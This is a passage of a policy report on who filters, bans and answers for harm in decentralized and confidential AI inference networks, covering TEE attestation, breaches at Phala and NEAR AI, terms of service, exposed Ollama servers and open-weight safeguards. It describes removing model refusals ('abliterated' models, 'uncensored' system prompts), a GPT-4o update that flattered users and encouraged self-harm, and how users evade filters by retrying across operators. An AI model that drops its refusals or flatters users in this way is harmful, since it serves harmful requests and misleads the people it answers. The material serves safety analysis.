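Confidential inference is meant to prevent this kind of theft. Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the model can't normally work on encrypted words, so something has to decrypt them. In most services, the operator's own software does that. A confidential service does it inside a TEE, the protected part of a processor, and gives the user a way to check what is running there:

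1. The provider publishes the source code that will handle prompts, along with a fingerprint of the finished program. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. When the protected machine starts, its hardware measures the software that it has loaded. It then signs a certificate, the attestation, using a key that traces back to the chipmaker.
3. The user's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint in the certificate with the published one. The certificate also vouches for an encryption key. Only the program inside the TEE holds the matching key needed for decryption.
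4. The user's software encrypts the prompt with that key. Any gateway on the way can still see which account it came from and roughly how long it is.
5. Inside the TEE, a small program called a proxy decrypts the prompt for the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

This is end-to-end encryption, with the protected program as one end. It depends heavily on the third step, because if nobody checks the certificate, an operator can supply its own key and read everything.

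Telegram promises users privacy on its *Cocoon* page but doesn't mention content filters there. Chutes also offers some confidential models. The approach is still rare. Miller estimates that providers using TEEs carry 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's traffic. But it is spreading beyond small networks, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

### What attestation failed to prevent

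Phala runs only TEE-based inference, yet it appears to be on OpenRouter's list. Miller says that the server the attackers reached was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE wasn't protecting the traffic, and that they also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which sat outside the TEE. Miller believes the hardware would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic passing through software in bypass mode.

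Phala had suffered a different attack five months earlier. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) describes a flaw in the control system that customers use to manage their confidential machines. An attacker used the flaw to add a malicious script to some of those machines, and the script may have read decrypted settings, which often include passwords. According to Phala's timeline, the attack lasted about a day, and a customer noticed it before the company's monitoring detected it.

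NEAR AI, another confidential provider, had the TEE switched on. According to its *Security Incident Report* (2026), an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the model processed them on one server. The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories and other data from 18 AI agents running outside the TEE. NEAR AI has fixed the flaw on all its servers. It acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the TEE.

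Attestation could not have revealed that problem, because it shows which program is running, not whether the program is safe. Someone has to read the code to check that, and teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every software version NEAR AI released since July. It noted in August that SGLang's control functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy protected those functions from outside access. Miller reports that teemoon still missed both flaws used in the attack: a control function that could run an intruder's code, and a flaw that let the intruder's request through the proxy.

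Most of this reviewing is unpaid. Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review of a component that NEAR AI and Phala share, and no provider that paid outsiders to report flaws in the software. In November a researcher known as KTibow reported a weakness in the encryption offered by Venice, the reseller. The key that protects the answer is sent outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request, so an insider could substitute another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's, had missed this.

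The hardware meant to hide prompts from operators can also be attacked. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) reported an attack on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of both Intel and AMD. The attacker needs control of the server and has to fit a small device to its memory, which then feeds the processor old encrypted data in place of new. A company that rents servers from a large data centre may reasonably decide that nobody will go to that trouble. In a decentralized network, though, the operator whom the TEE is supposed to shut out already has control of the server and physical access to it.

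After an earlier hardware attack called WireTap, Phala replaced an older Intel technology with newer Intel and Nvidia protections, which it said were outside the attack's scope. But DDRop works against the newer Intel protection. After another attack on the newer type of memory, Phala announced "Proof-of-Cloud", which it says will extend verification from the protected environment to the rack that holds the machine. If that means accepting only machines in known data centres, it would make physical tampering harder but exclude people who want to contribute a computer from home.

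### Which checks survive encryption

When confidentiality holds, the operator can't screen requests or answers. The table compares AI Horde's arrangement with the places where a confidential network could run the same checks.

| Check | On AI Horde | With encrypted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter on requests | Gateway | User's device, application, or code inside the TEE |
| Operator's own blocklist | Worker | Only if the protected code offers it as a setting |
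| Scan of the finished output | Worker | User's device, application, or code inside the TEE |
| Flagging accounts | Gateway | Application, or gateway if the protected code reports flagged requests |
| Logging suspect requests | Gateway | Application, or gateway if the protected code releases them |

Refusals trained into the model still work, because encryption doesn't change how the model responds once it has the prompt. But a confidential service can offer models without those refusals. In late October 2026, NEAR AI launched "abliterated" models, altered to remove their refusals, for cybersecurity work. By early November it had opened its uncensored models to every account, though it said it enforces limits elsewhere.

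A filter on the user's device can read the prompt before encryption. This suits a parent or employer who controls the device, but it does little to stop users who control their own devices and want harmful answers.

The application developer can filter more reliably by passing prompts through its own server before encrypting them. But the developer can then read every prompt, so the user has to trust the developer instead of the operator. If the application encrypts prompts on the user's phone, the developer can't read them or filter them on its server. A developer that advertises both privacy and filtering should explain where the filter runs.

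The remaining option is to put the filter inside the TEE, between the proxy and the model, where it can read the decrypted prompt and block it if necessary without revealing anything to the operator. In one respect, this is better than AI Horde's image scan, which volunteers can delete from the worker software. Here the operator can neither choose nor remove the filter, because changing the protected code would change its fingerprint and the attestation would no longer match.

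That benefit depends on who checks the attestation. Users have a strong reason to check it for privacy, because they are harmed if the operator can read their prompts. Someone who wants instructions for making a weapon has no reason to confirm that a filter is running and would probably prefer that it wasn't. The gateway or the network therefore has to check, and refuse to send work to machines whose certificate doesn't include the filter. It would also need to catch mistakes like Phala's, since a bypass mode that turns off the protection could leave the filter unverified too.

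Users can verify a confidential service only because its code is public, but this also lets anyone study any filter in that code and test it in private. AI Horde has the same problem because its founder publishes its filter's code. A network could keep the filter's settings secret, but users would then have to trust that the filter blocks only what the network claims.

Banning users is harder still. If a filter blocks requests without reporting them, the same person can keep trying indefinitely. The protected code could send the gateway a warning each time it blocks a request, without including the text, and the gateway could match the warnings to accounts. The classifier in the earlier example catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. An innocent user who sends 1,000 requests would trigger about 10 warnings, while someone who sends only 20 requests, all harmful,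 would trigger about 18. Those totals are fairly close, but they are about 1% and 90% of each user's requests, so a gateway that compares warnings with total requests could distinguish these two users quite well. It would have more trouble detecting someone who hides a few harmful requests among hundreds of ordinary ones.

Even a warning without text reveals to the gateway that a particular account sent something the filter flagged. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, most individual warnings would be false. The protected code could count flagged requests itself and report an account only when their share became suspicious. However, the network may spread one account's requests across many machines, so those machines would need a shared, protected record of who had sent what. That record would complicate the system and give attackers another target.

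When the filter runs inside protected code, a moderator can read the request and check the filter's decision only if that code releases the text. A network could allow this for the most serious categories, but it would then have to tell users that their prompts are private only until a classifier flags them.

### When each machine sees only part of the computation

In split-model networks such as Petals, each machine handles only the lists of numbers that pass through its few layers of the model, so AI Horde's blocklists and regular expressions would have no text to match. An operator could in principle screen the numbers instead, because they carry information about the subject of a conversation. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect particular topics in them. A probe works only with the model and layer it was trained on, so the network would need a separate probe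 for each set of layers it screened, and a new set of probes for each model it added. Probes might also detect little on machines near the start of the chain, because the early layers have done less of the processing that extracts the text's meaning.

If a probe flagged a request, the operator could stop processing it but would have no text to check the flag against. The user could then try another machine that holds the same layers, so refusals would block the request only if every operator with those layers ran a similar probe.

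Privacy is weak in this design too, because Petals has no equivalent of attestation to show that an operator isn't trying to reconstruct the words from the numbers. A dishonest volunteer may therefore be able to read the prompt, even though honest volunteers can't easily screen it for harm. Running each group of layers inside a TEE would address the privacy problem, but it would exclude volunteers whose home graphics cards don't support it.

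## What do the networks' own terms say about responsibility?

The terms of service that Chutes, Akash and AI Power Grid publish ban harmful uses, let the network remove offenders, and put most of the responsibility on users. They don't require developers or operators to screen requests, though a network's terms could create that duty. Chutes and Akash also use indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses and legal costs.

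Chutes' *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 1 November, are the most detailed. They cover users, application developers, hardware operators and the outside companies that serve some of Chutes' models separately.

### Users and developers answer for content on Chutes

Chutes makes each user "solely responsible" for deciding what to submit and how to use the answer. Users must also review every answer before they rely on it or publish it.

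Chutes' terms hold application developers responsible for their end users' actions as if those actions were their own. Developers must keep out anyone under 18, tell people that a machine generates the answers, keep access keys private, and act promptly when Chutes notifies them of a violation. They must also get their end users to accept similar terms and to waive any claim against Chutes or the outside companies.

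That list doesn't include an input filter or an output check. A developer with no filter could apparently comply until an end user does something prohibited, and would then be responsible for it. This gives an established business a good reason to filter, but gives less reason to a developer with few assets to lose.

Chutes doesn't review requests or answers in advance, and it says its right to act against users creates no duty to monitor them. Anyone can email a report, and Chutes reviews those that are "reasonably substantiated". It can then remove content, suspend an access key or close an account. It also reports apparent child sexual abuse material to a US clearing house, as federal law requires.

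Relying on reports works best when someone notices the harm. The victim of a fake sexual image may find it online and complain. But someone who asks for help making a nerve agent is usually the only person who sees the answer, and they won't report themselves. Chutes may also have little to examine when a report does arrive. According to its *Privacy Policy*, Chutes doesn't normally store the content of requests made through its programming interface, although it can keep specific records to investigate a credible violation.

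Chutes customers can also deploy their own code or models for others to use. Chutes doesn't review these deployments and makes the customer solely responsible for them. Someone could therefore offer a model with its refusals removed, and Chutes might learn of it only from a complaint. It can take down any deployment it reasonably believes breaks its terms or poses a risk to anyone.

### The rules depend on who can read the prompt

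Chutes divides its models into confidential and standard. The confidential models run on independent operators' hardware, inside TEEs designed to stop the operator from reading prompts. All other models are standard, and an outside company may serve them on its own machines. That company's staff and systems can read the content while processing it.

Section 5 of the terms applies to both groups and bans, among other things, sexual content about minors, work on weapons that could cause mass casualties, malware, and sexual depictions of real people without their consent. Schedule 1 applies only to standard models and also bans all sexually explicit content, graphic violence, content that promotes gambling, and political campaigning at scale. An adult can therefore write legal erotic fiction with a confidential model, unless that model's own licence forbids it, but not with a standard model.

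Chutes also offers end-to-end encryption for confidential models, which stops its own servers from reading prompts. Without it, those servers may briefly read a prompt to route it.

| | Standard model | Confidential model | Confidential model with end-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text | The outside company, and Chutes briefly | Chutes briefly | Neither Chutes nor the operator |
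| Section 5 bans | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| Schedule 1 ban on explicit sexual content | Applies | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Filters described | The outside company may run its own | None | None |
| Records for safety purposes | The outside company may keep flagged content for up to two years, and Chutes may keep records for an investigation | Chutes may keep records for an investigation | Chutes has no readable text to keep |

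The strictest rules therefore apply where an outside company may be able to read the text and enforce them. Chutes doesn't explain the split, but the outside companies probably asked for it. They can require Chutes to suspend a user immediately, and any change they require to the terms can take effect without the usual 14 days' notice. Schedule 1 covers every standard model, even when no outside company handled the request.

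But developers can't rely on the outside companies' filters. Chutes says only that these companies "may" filter, block or alter content, and that it doesn't control how they do so. It also doesn't normally name the company behind a model. Business customers with a data processing agreement can ask for a list, but other developers may be unable to find out which company, if any, filters their requests.

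If a developer uses Chutes' fallback option, Chutes may automatically route a request to a standard model. An erotic fiction application could then break Schedule 1 without its developer knowing which model had answered. To avoid this, the developer has to request a confidential model by its exact identifier.

Section 5 is hard to enforce on confidential models because end-to-end encryption prevents both Chutes and the operators from checking prompts. Chutes can still close an account after a complaint. The filters it describes belong to outside companies that run their own infrastructure, which is the least decentralized part of the service.

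### Hardware operators get the least protection

Chutes' terms impose no duties on hardware operators, because the agreement is only between Chutes and its users. The terms also disclaim any liability of operators and outside model companies to users, but they give the outside companies several protections that operators don't get.

Users promise to indemnify Chutes and each outside company, but not the operators. They also promise not to bring claims against the outside companies. Developers must obtain a waiver from end users that covers only Chutes and the outside companies.

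Operators may not be able to rely on the disclaimer. A contract can name outsiders as third-party beneficiaries, who can then enforce parts of it. Chutes gives this status to the outside companies for several sections, including the one that limits liability, and states that nobody else has it. If a user sued an operator and the operator cited the disclaimer, the user could reply that the operator has no right to enforce it. An arbitrator or court might still give the disclaimer some weight, since the user agreed to it.

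Bargaining power may explain the difference. The outside companies have their own contracts with Chutes and could refuse to serve its customers without an indemnity. A single operator has much less influence. Some operators may be covered by a separate agreement, but the users' terms give them very little protection.

### An injured stranger isn't bound by the terms

Suppose someone uses Chutes to make a sexual image of a classmate who has no Chutes account, then posts it online. The classmate never agreed to Chutes' terms, and a contract generally can't take away the rights of someone who isn't a party to it. Chutes describes its terms as an agreement between "you and Chutes", and the disclaimer for operators covers only liability "to you".

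The limits that a user accepts therefore don't bind the classmate. Chutes caps its total liability to users at the greater of $10,000 and the fees they paid in the previous 30 days, with exceptions such as fraud and gross negligence. Users also agree to individual arbitration, unless they opt out within 30 days, and give up class actions. The classmate could sue the user, the developer, Chutes, the outside company or the hardware operator in court. Whether any of them owes compensation depends on the law rather than Chutes' terms.

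An application's developer, however, is supposed to obtain a waiver from each end user. If the developer doesn't, the end user hasn't waived anything, and the developer has broken its agreement with Chutes.

The terms can still affect who ends up paying. If a court ordered Chutes to pay the classmate $200,000, Chutes could demand that sum and its legal costs from the user who made the image. If the user had only $5,000, Chutes would have to cover at least $195,000 itself. If the court ordered a hardware operator to pay instead, the operator would have no indemnity from the user under these terms, though it might be able to seek a contribution from others at fault under general law. Chutes also doesn't apply the indemnity to consumers where consumer law forbids it.

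None of this helps the classmate prove a claim. An indemnity moves a loss between companies and users after someone has established liability, and it's worth only what whoever gave it can pay.

### Other networks make different choices

Akash, a marketplace for computing power, lets people rent out certain gaming graphics cards from home through its Homenode programme. Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) for the programme are a contract between these hosts and Overclock Labs, the company behind it. Hosts promise not to "assist, permit, or enable" illegal use of the service by anyone else. They also indemnify the company against claims arising from other people's use of the service through their devices, "with or without your assistance".

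If a stranger used a host's graphics card to make illegal images and a victim sued Overclock Labs, the company could therefore try to recover its costs from the host. It limits its own liability to the greater of $100 or what the host paid it in the previous six months. The limit refers to liability "to any party", but it can't bind a victim who never agreed to the terms.

A home host would struggle to prevent illegal use without the right tools. Murty (2024), in *Provider Content Moderation*, proposed that Akash build software to let providers block applications that violate the providers' own policies. It would use a database of known offensive applications in each region, which providers could edit. The proposal was still a draft in July 2025, with an estimated completion date of 31 December 2026. Because the database would identify applications and not individual prompts, even the finished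 software would probably miss a harmful request sent through an ordinary chat application.

Akash's own chat application, AkashChat, has separate *Terms of Service* (2025), which make users responsible for the content they generate and share and require them to indemnify AkashChat, Akash Network and their affiliates. It is unclear whether "Akash Network" includes the independent provider whose machine ran the model. AkashChat limits any liability to the amount the user paid, which it gives as "currently $0". It can review content and suspend accounts, but people can also use the service without an account. AkashChat controls access without an account by internet address, so a banned user might return by changing theirs.

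OctaSpace rents out whole machines, and its *Terms & Conditions* (2026) forbid operators to access, copy or monitor a customer's content. This protects customers from the kind of theft that Dragos found, but it also effectively forbids operators to filter prompts. Yet under the same terms, operators must not permit illegal use of the service. An operator could comply with both rules by acting on outside evidence, such as a complaint about an attack coming from its machine.

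OctaSpace doesn't continuously monitor content either. It says it usually learns of violations from reports or after the fact, and it lists operators among those who might report them. It can suspend customers and operators, and withhold operators' pay.

AI Power Grid sends text and image requests to workers who can read them. Its undated *Use and Privacy Policy* makes users solely responsible for what they generate. It bans sexually explicit content, with exceptions for scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work. The network may monitor compliance, block content, suspend users and report violations to the authorities "when necessary". The policy mentions safety measures but doesn't describe them.

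AI Power Grid's policy commits its workers to very little. The network says it expects them to maintain "appropriate security and privacy practices", and it warns users against including sensitive information in prompts. The policy does not require users to indemnify anyone. It limits the liability of AI Power Grid and its affiliates, who may not include independent workers.

Some networks put operators and customers under different contracts, so readers need both to work out who is responsible for what. For example, Salad's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) include one document for "Chefs", who earn rewards by running its desktop app, and another for customers. Dispersed, the Render Network's AI service, warns people not to become operators unless they are fully comfortable with the risks.

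Gonka appears to have no terms of service. It describes itself as a protocol, not a company, and tells hosts that the code always prevails over the documentation. A network-wide duty to filter would therefore probably have to come from the code, which hosts can change by vote. The community brokers who connect developers to the network may have their own terms.

Cocoon doesn't appear to have terms of use or content rules either, though it publishes instructions for developers and GPU owners. Telegram's general terms may cover people who use Cocoon through the Telegram app.

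Having no terms doesn't free a network's participants from responsibility. A Gonka user who suffers harm hasn't accepted a liability cap or agreed to arbitration, so in that respect the user is better off than a Chutes customer. But finding someone to sue is hard, since the user may know only a host's wallet address.

The table compares the terms of six services.

| Network | Who must filter | Who may ban | Who reports abuse | Who indemnifies whom | What operators promise |
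|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | Nobody, though outside companies may filter standard models | Chutes, sometimes at an outside company's demand | Anyone can report to Chutes, which passes on apparent child abuse material | Users and developers indemnify Chutes and the outside companies | Nothing in the users' terms |
| Akash Homenode | Nobody | Akash can remove hosts | Anyone can email Akash | Hosts indemnify Akash | Not to permit or enable illegal use |
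| AkashChat | Nobody | AkashChat | Anyone can contact Akash | Users indemnify AkashChat, Akash Network and affiliates | Nothing in the users' terms |
| AI Power Grid | Nobody | The network | The network, "when necessary" | Nobody | Nothing firm, though the network expects them to protect privacy |
| Gonka | No terms found | No terms found, though hosts can vote to change which gateways may connect | No terms found | No terms found | Valid work and uptime, backed by a deposit |
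| Cocoon | No terms found | No terms found | No terms found | No terms found | No terms found |

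## How does responsibility differ when people run open-weight models themselves?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can self-host it, which means running it on hardware they own or rent instead of through a decentralized network. A self-hoster controls every safety check, while a decentralized network splits the checks among several parties. Responsibility in these networks is hard to assign partly because of that split and partly because the weights are open.

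### Who holds each check in four settings

The table compares a closed service, such as ChatGPT, with three ways to run an open-weight model. In the first three settings, an application developer who builds on the service can add their own system prompt, filters and bans.

| Check | Closed service | Open-weight model, one hosting company | Open-weight model, decentralized network | Self-hosting |
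|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Model developer, who can repair them at any time | Model developer until release, then the host | Model developer until release, then whoever controls the copy that runs | Model developer until release, then the user |
| Choice of model | Model developer | Host | Voters, gateway or operator | User |
| System prompt | Model developer | Host | Gateway or operator, if the text is readable | User |
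| Input filter and output check | Model developer | Host | Gateway or operator, if the text is readable | User |
| Account bans | Model developer | Host | Gateway | Nobody |
| Logging and reporting | Model developer | Host | Gateway knows the account, and the operator may have only the text | User, if anyone |

With a closed service, the model developer can also undo a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched back to the previous version. It couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

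When one company hosts an open-weight model, it takes over most of the checks, and the model developer no longer sees what users ask. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends that companies offering online inference monitor it directly and enforce their terms. But the filters don't come with the model. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, observe that most closed models have some built-in filtering, while people who build on open models must choose among safety tools that often duplicate each other or don't work together. A host may therefore offer no filter, but its customers at least know which company to ask about it.

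Partnership on AI's guidance doesn't fit decentralized networks well because they divide the host's job among the gateway, the operators and the protocol designer. Under the guidance, hosting services should monitor use, but compute providers have no safety measures to carry out. A node operator resembles both, so it could reasonably claim to be a compute provider while a victim claims it is a hosting service.

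Self-hosting gives all these roles to one party, but its effect on filtering depends on who the users are. A business that runs a model for its own customers controls the accounts, the requests and the machine, so it can filter almost as thoroughly as a closed service. Someone who runs a model alone at home has the same controls but is also the user. A filter can still prevent accidents, such as a child seeing violent text, but the owner can switch it off. Outsiders can't easily intervene either. Sokhansanj (2025) argues in *Local AI Governance* that safeguards fail when users control the code and that regulators can't see models running on personal devices.

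### The exposed Ollama hosts

Some self-hosted models are less private than their owners think. Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models, normally accepts requests only from its own computer. Changing one setting can open it to the whole internet, and Ollama doesn't ask for a password. According to *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the standard instructions for installing it with Docker, a popular tool for packaging software, also make it accept connections from other machines.

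*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by the security research group SentinelLABS with the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for machines that anyone could reach this way. Over 293 days, the study recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 exposed hosts in 130 countries. About 23,000 of these hosts formed a persistent core that produced most of the observations, while 36% of the hosts appeared only once.

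More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, which lets a model run code or operate other software. SentinelLABS considered this the most serious risk because a stranger's prompt could trigger actions on the owner's systems. At least 201 hosts had a standard "uncensored" system prompt that removed the model's safety instructions. That is about 0.1% of the hosts, but the researchers could see only some of the prompts. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reports a broader measure from the same research, which found that 7.5% of the visible system prompts could enable harmful activity.

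The researchers also tried to classify each host by network type. One method left 16% unclassified, and another left 19%. SentinelLABS described nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous, which overstates the finding. A host with no label in a database can still be traceable, since the internet provider that issued its address may know which customer had it.

SentinelLABS called the pattern a "governance inversion". Rules for AI services usually assume that a few companies run the models and can enforce conditions on everyone who uses them. Here, thousands of households and small server owners ran the models but depended on a few developers to make them. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 ranked first, second and third by every count the researchers used. These developers are easy to find but had no control over the machines, whose operators were hard to find.

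Decentralized networks share part of this problem because they also run a few popular models on scattered machines. Unlike the exposed hosts, though, a network usually has a gateway between the user and the machine.

Xu's team scanned the internet daily for a year and found 152,137 addresses, but only about 13,000 on an average day. About 26% of the addresses appeared on only one day. Home internet connections often change address, so the total may count the same machine several times.

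The two teams also disagree about where the machines are. By one of SentinelLABS's classifications, 56% of hosts were on the networks of telephone and internet companies, which include home connections. Xu's team counted each address once for every day it appeared and found that ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of the total. The second finding weakens the inversion argument, because hosting companies have contracts with their customers and can warn them or cut them off. Xu's team suggests that hosting companies alert customers with exposed machines and that software makers provide safer instructions for remote access.

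Most of these owners probably never meant to offer a service, unlike node operators, who choose to run strangers' requests, often for payment. An owner who left a server open by mistake may have been careless.

SentinelLABS recorded which models and features the exposed hosts listed, but not what strangers asked them to do, so its data can't show whether the hosts were misused. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a later scan by the security company Rapid7, which found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%) on 10 November. The signs were in the servers' lists of models, where 3,091 servers had entries with names such as "verif_sys" that look like labels from automated scanners. These entries show that strangers had changed the lists, but not that they had generated anything harmful. Someone who only sent prompts would leave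 no trace in a list of models, so the scan can't rule out much wider use.

### What model developers can still do after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't monitor how people use them, ban anyone or recall the copies. Its influence comes from what it does before release and what it asks of others afterwards.

Training choices last longest, but they don't last reliably. According to University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

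Some developers try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data instead, so that the model has less to reveal if its refusals disappear. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this one of the most durable defences available. Casper and colleagues write that it appears to work when developers remove material on a whole scientific field, but not for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. However, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines a leading experiment by O'Brien, one of Casper's co-authors, and argues that the apparent durability came from the way the experiment represented the model's parameters. It concludes that filtering training data may do little or nothing to resist tampering.

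Fragile refusals are still useful because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But only one person has to remove them and share the modified model. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". A node operator can download one of these as easily as the original. Tse and colleagues therefore see the platforms that distribute models as one of the main remaining places to control access.

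A developer can also delay publishing the weights, a step it can't undo. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote Tse's framework, first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If the tests had found a serious problem, Z.AI could have kept the weights private.

#### Licences and use policies

Many developers attach a use policy to their models, either inside the licence or as a separate document. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared 30 developers' policies, including 12 from developers that released their main models' weights. Most banned fraud, harassment, malware and similar uses, but they varied widely in detail. Stability AI listed more than 45 prohibited uses, while the policy for Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, listed only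 a few. OpenAI's policy for gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, only requires users to obey the law.

Licence restrictions on how a model is used are hard to enforce. Klyman found that nobody had yet tested in court whether developers could enforce the use restrictions in one common family of licences, and that few people were employed to enforce them. Partnership on AI adds that usually only the rights holder, or someone acting for it, can enforce a licence. The restrictions may still influence businesses that want to follow the rules, even if they don't stop criminals.

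Licences could matter more on a decentralized network than for someone running a model at home, because the gateway's operator is easier to find and has more to lose. Falcon 180B's licence, for example, prohibited people from hosting the model through a programming interface, which would rule out most network use. A developer that wanted to keep its model off unfiltered networks could use a narrower condition that allows hosting only with an input filter. But a network with no company behind it, or one whose operators are hard to identify, could ignore the condition as easily as a self-hoster could.

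A model can also lose its conditions of use when people pass on copies. Apertus, the Swiss model that Public AI offers, has an open-source licence, Apache 2.0, and a separate use policy that people must accept before they download it from Hugging Face. A commenter in *Apertus*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, argues that if someone who accepted the policy passes the model on under the Apache licence, the next recipient doesn't have to accept the policy. The first version's policy also requires users to indemnify the two universities behind the model, ETH Zurich and EPFL. An operator who downloaded the model directly would therefore owe that indemnity, while one who got it from another operator might not.

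#### Classifiers and filters for deployers

Some developers publish a separate classifier with their model, as Meta does with Llama Guard. Anyone with the weights can switch it off, so it won't stop a determined user. Tse and colleagues still recommend such tools because they prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give application developers a starting point. On a network, a gateway could run the classifier for everyone, but the model developer can't make it do so.

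Apertus shows that asking deployers to apply a filter can achieve little. Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, the page for the first version, advised users to download and apply an output filter every six months. The filter was supposed to remove from the model's answers any personal data that people had asked the developers to delete. According to the use policy, it would be a file of hash values, which are short codes computed from pieces of text. Software could compute the same codes from an answer and remove any matches, so the file would not have to list people's details in plain text.

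But the same page said that no filter was available yet. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the page for a version dated 14 July 2026 (Swiss National AI Institute, 2026), still says "Currently no output filter is provided". The developers now plan to handle deletion requests by updating the training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and they strongly advise users to download the new weights every six months. The filter was never meant to catch weapons instructions or other harmful content, so a network that serves Apertus can't rely on it for safety.

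Replacing the weights moves the work from the person running the model back to the developer, but self-hosters still have to install the update, and they may not bother. When Xu's team checked five security fixes for Ollama, fewer than 3% of the addresses with a vulnerable version had upgraded by the end of the study. Those fixes were for the program, not the models, but the result suggests that many owners set up a server and then leave it alone.

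On a decentralized network, an operator who updates alone could be suspected of model substitution if the network's verification system still checks for the old weights. The network has to approve the update and tell every operator when to switch. This is easier for Public AI because one organization runs its gateway, and the filters there already cover personal data.

People disagree about how much more developers should do. Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, told Carrier Management that responsibility is shared once a lab releases a model. Adams thinks labs aren't responsible for every misuse but keep a "duty of care" to anticipate foreseeable harm, document risks, and provide tools and guidance. Meta declined to answer the publication's questions about developers' responsibilities. Adams's standard seems sensible, but it doesn't settle what happens when a lab publishes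 a good classifier and nobody on a network runs it.

### Does a network add risk beyond the open weights?

One argument is that a network adds almost no risk, because the models are already public and shutting the network down wouldn't remove any copies. Researchers call the relevant measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that something adds to what people can already do. Tse and colleagues apply it to model releases, arguing that a new model adds little risk if it only repeats capabilities that people can get cheaply elsewhere. By the same logic, a network that serves a model adds little risk if its users could easily run that model themselves or buy access from an ordinary company.

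Most people can't run the largest models, though. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so it would need seven gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Hardware limits are visible in SentinelLABS's data on self-hosters, where the most common models on the exposed hosts had 8 to 14 billion parameters and 72% of the compression formats were 4-bit. Tse and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, arguing that the need for hardware and expertise concentrates the risk from the largest open models among well-resourced actors.

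On a decentralized network, users don't need hardware that can run the model. They need only a laptop and a small payment, or no payment on AI Horde. If an operator offers a model with its refusals removed, users don't need the skill to remove them either. This access also helps people who mean no harm, including safety researchers who can't afford the hardware.

Commercial hosts also let people use open-weight models without owning the hardware, so the fairest comparison for a network is often a commercial host. The network adds risk when it serves someone the host would have refused or banned, which could happen because it accepts anonymous payment, carries uncensored models or can't read its users' prompts. A network that filters as well as a typical host adds little risk, and some hosts may filter less than AI Horde does.

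A network can also be safer than self-hosting, because checks can be added to its accounts, payments and gateways. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Someone who runs such a model at home faces no filter, whereas on AI Horde they would face a text filter and an image scan, and could lose their account. These checks only affect people who use the network instead of their own machine, and the most determined offenders probably won't use it.

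Suppose 100 people want harmful help from a large open-weight model, only five of them can run it themselves, and no commercial host will serve them. Without a network, five succeed. If an unfiltered network offers the model, all 100 can succeed. If the network has a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and each person tries once, about 10 of the other 95 get through, for a total of about 15. The filter prevents most of the added harm, but three times as many people succeed than without the network.

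Now suppose the model is small enough for 80 of the 100 people to run at home. The filtered network then raises the number who get an answer from 80 to 82, and an unfiltered one would raise it to at most 100. The network's checks therefore matter most for large models, because the people they stop have few other ways to get an answer. A network with limited money for filtering should spend it on large models first.

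Repeated attempts would raise all the network's figures unless the gateway banned people who kept trying, which is harder when prompts are encrypted.

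## Why can harmful requests get through when most operators filter?

When node operators do the filtering, only one operator's filter checks each request, no matter how many operators have one. If that filter blocks a harmful request, the user can resend it and may reach an operator who filters badly or not at all. This is a weakest-link problem because the user needs only one operator to answer.

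### The weakest-link calculation

Suppose a share *s* of operators filter, each filter catches a share *c* of harmful requests, and the network assigns requests to operators at random. The network blocks a harmful request only if it reaches an operator with a filter and the filter catches it, which has a probability of *s* × *c*. A user who tries *k* times gets nothing only if the network blocks every attempt, so:

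chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (*sc*)ᵏ

If 95% of operators filter and each filter catches 95% of harmful requests, the chance that a harmful request is blocked, *sc*, is 0.9025. The user then has about a 10% chance of getting an answer on the first try and a 64% chance of getting at least one in ten tries.

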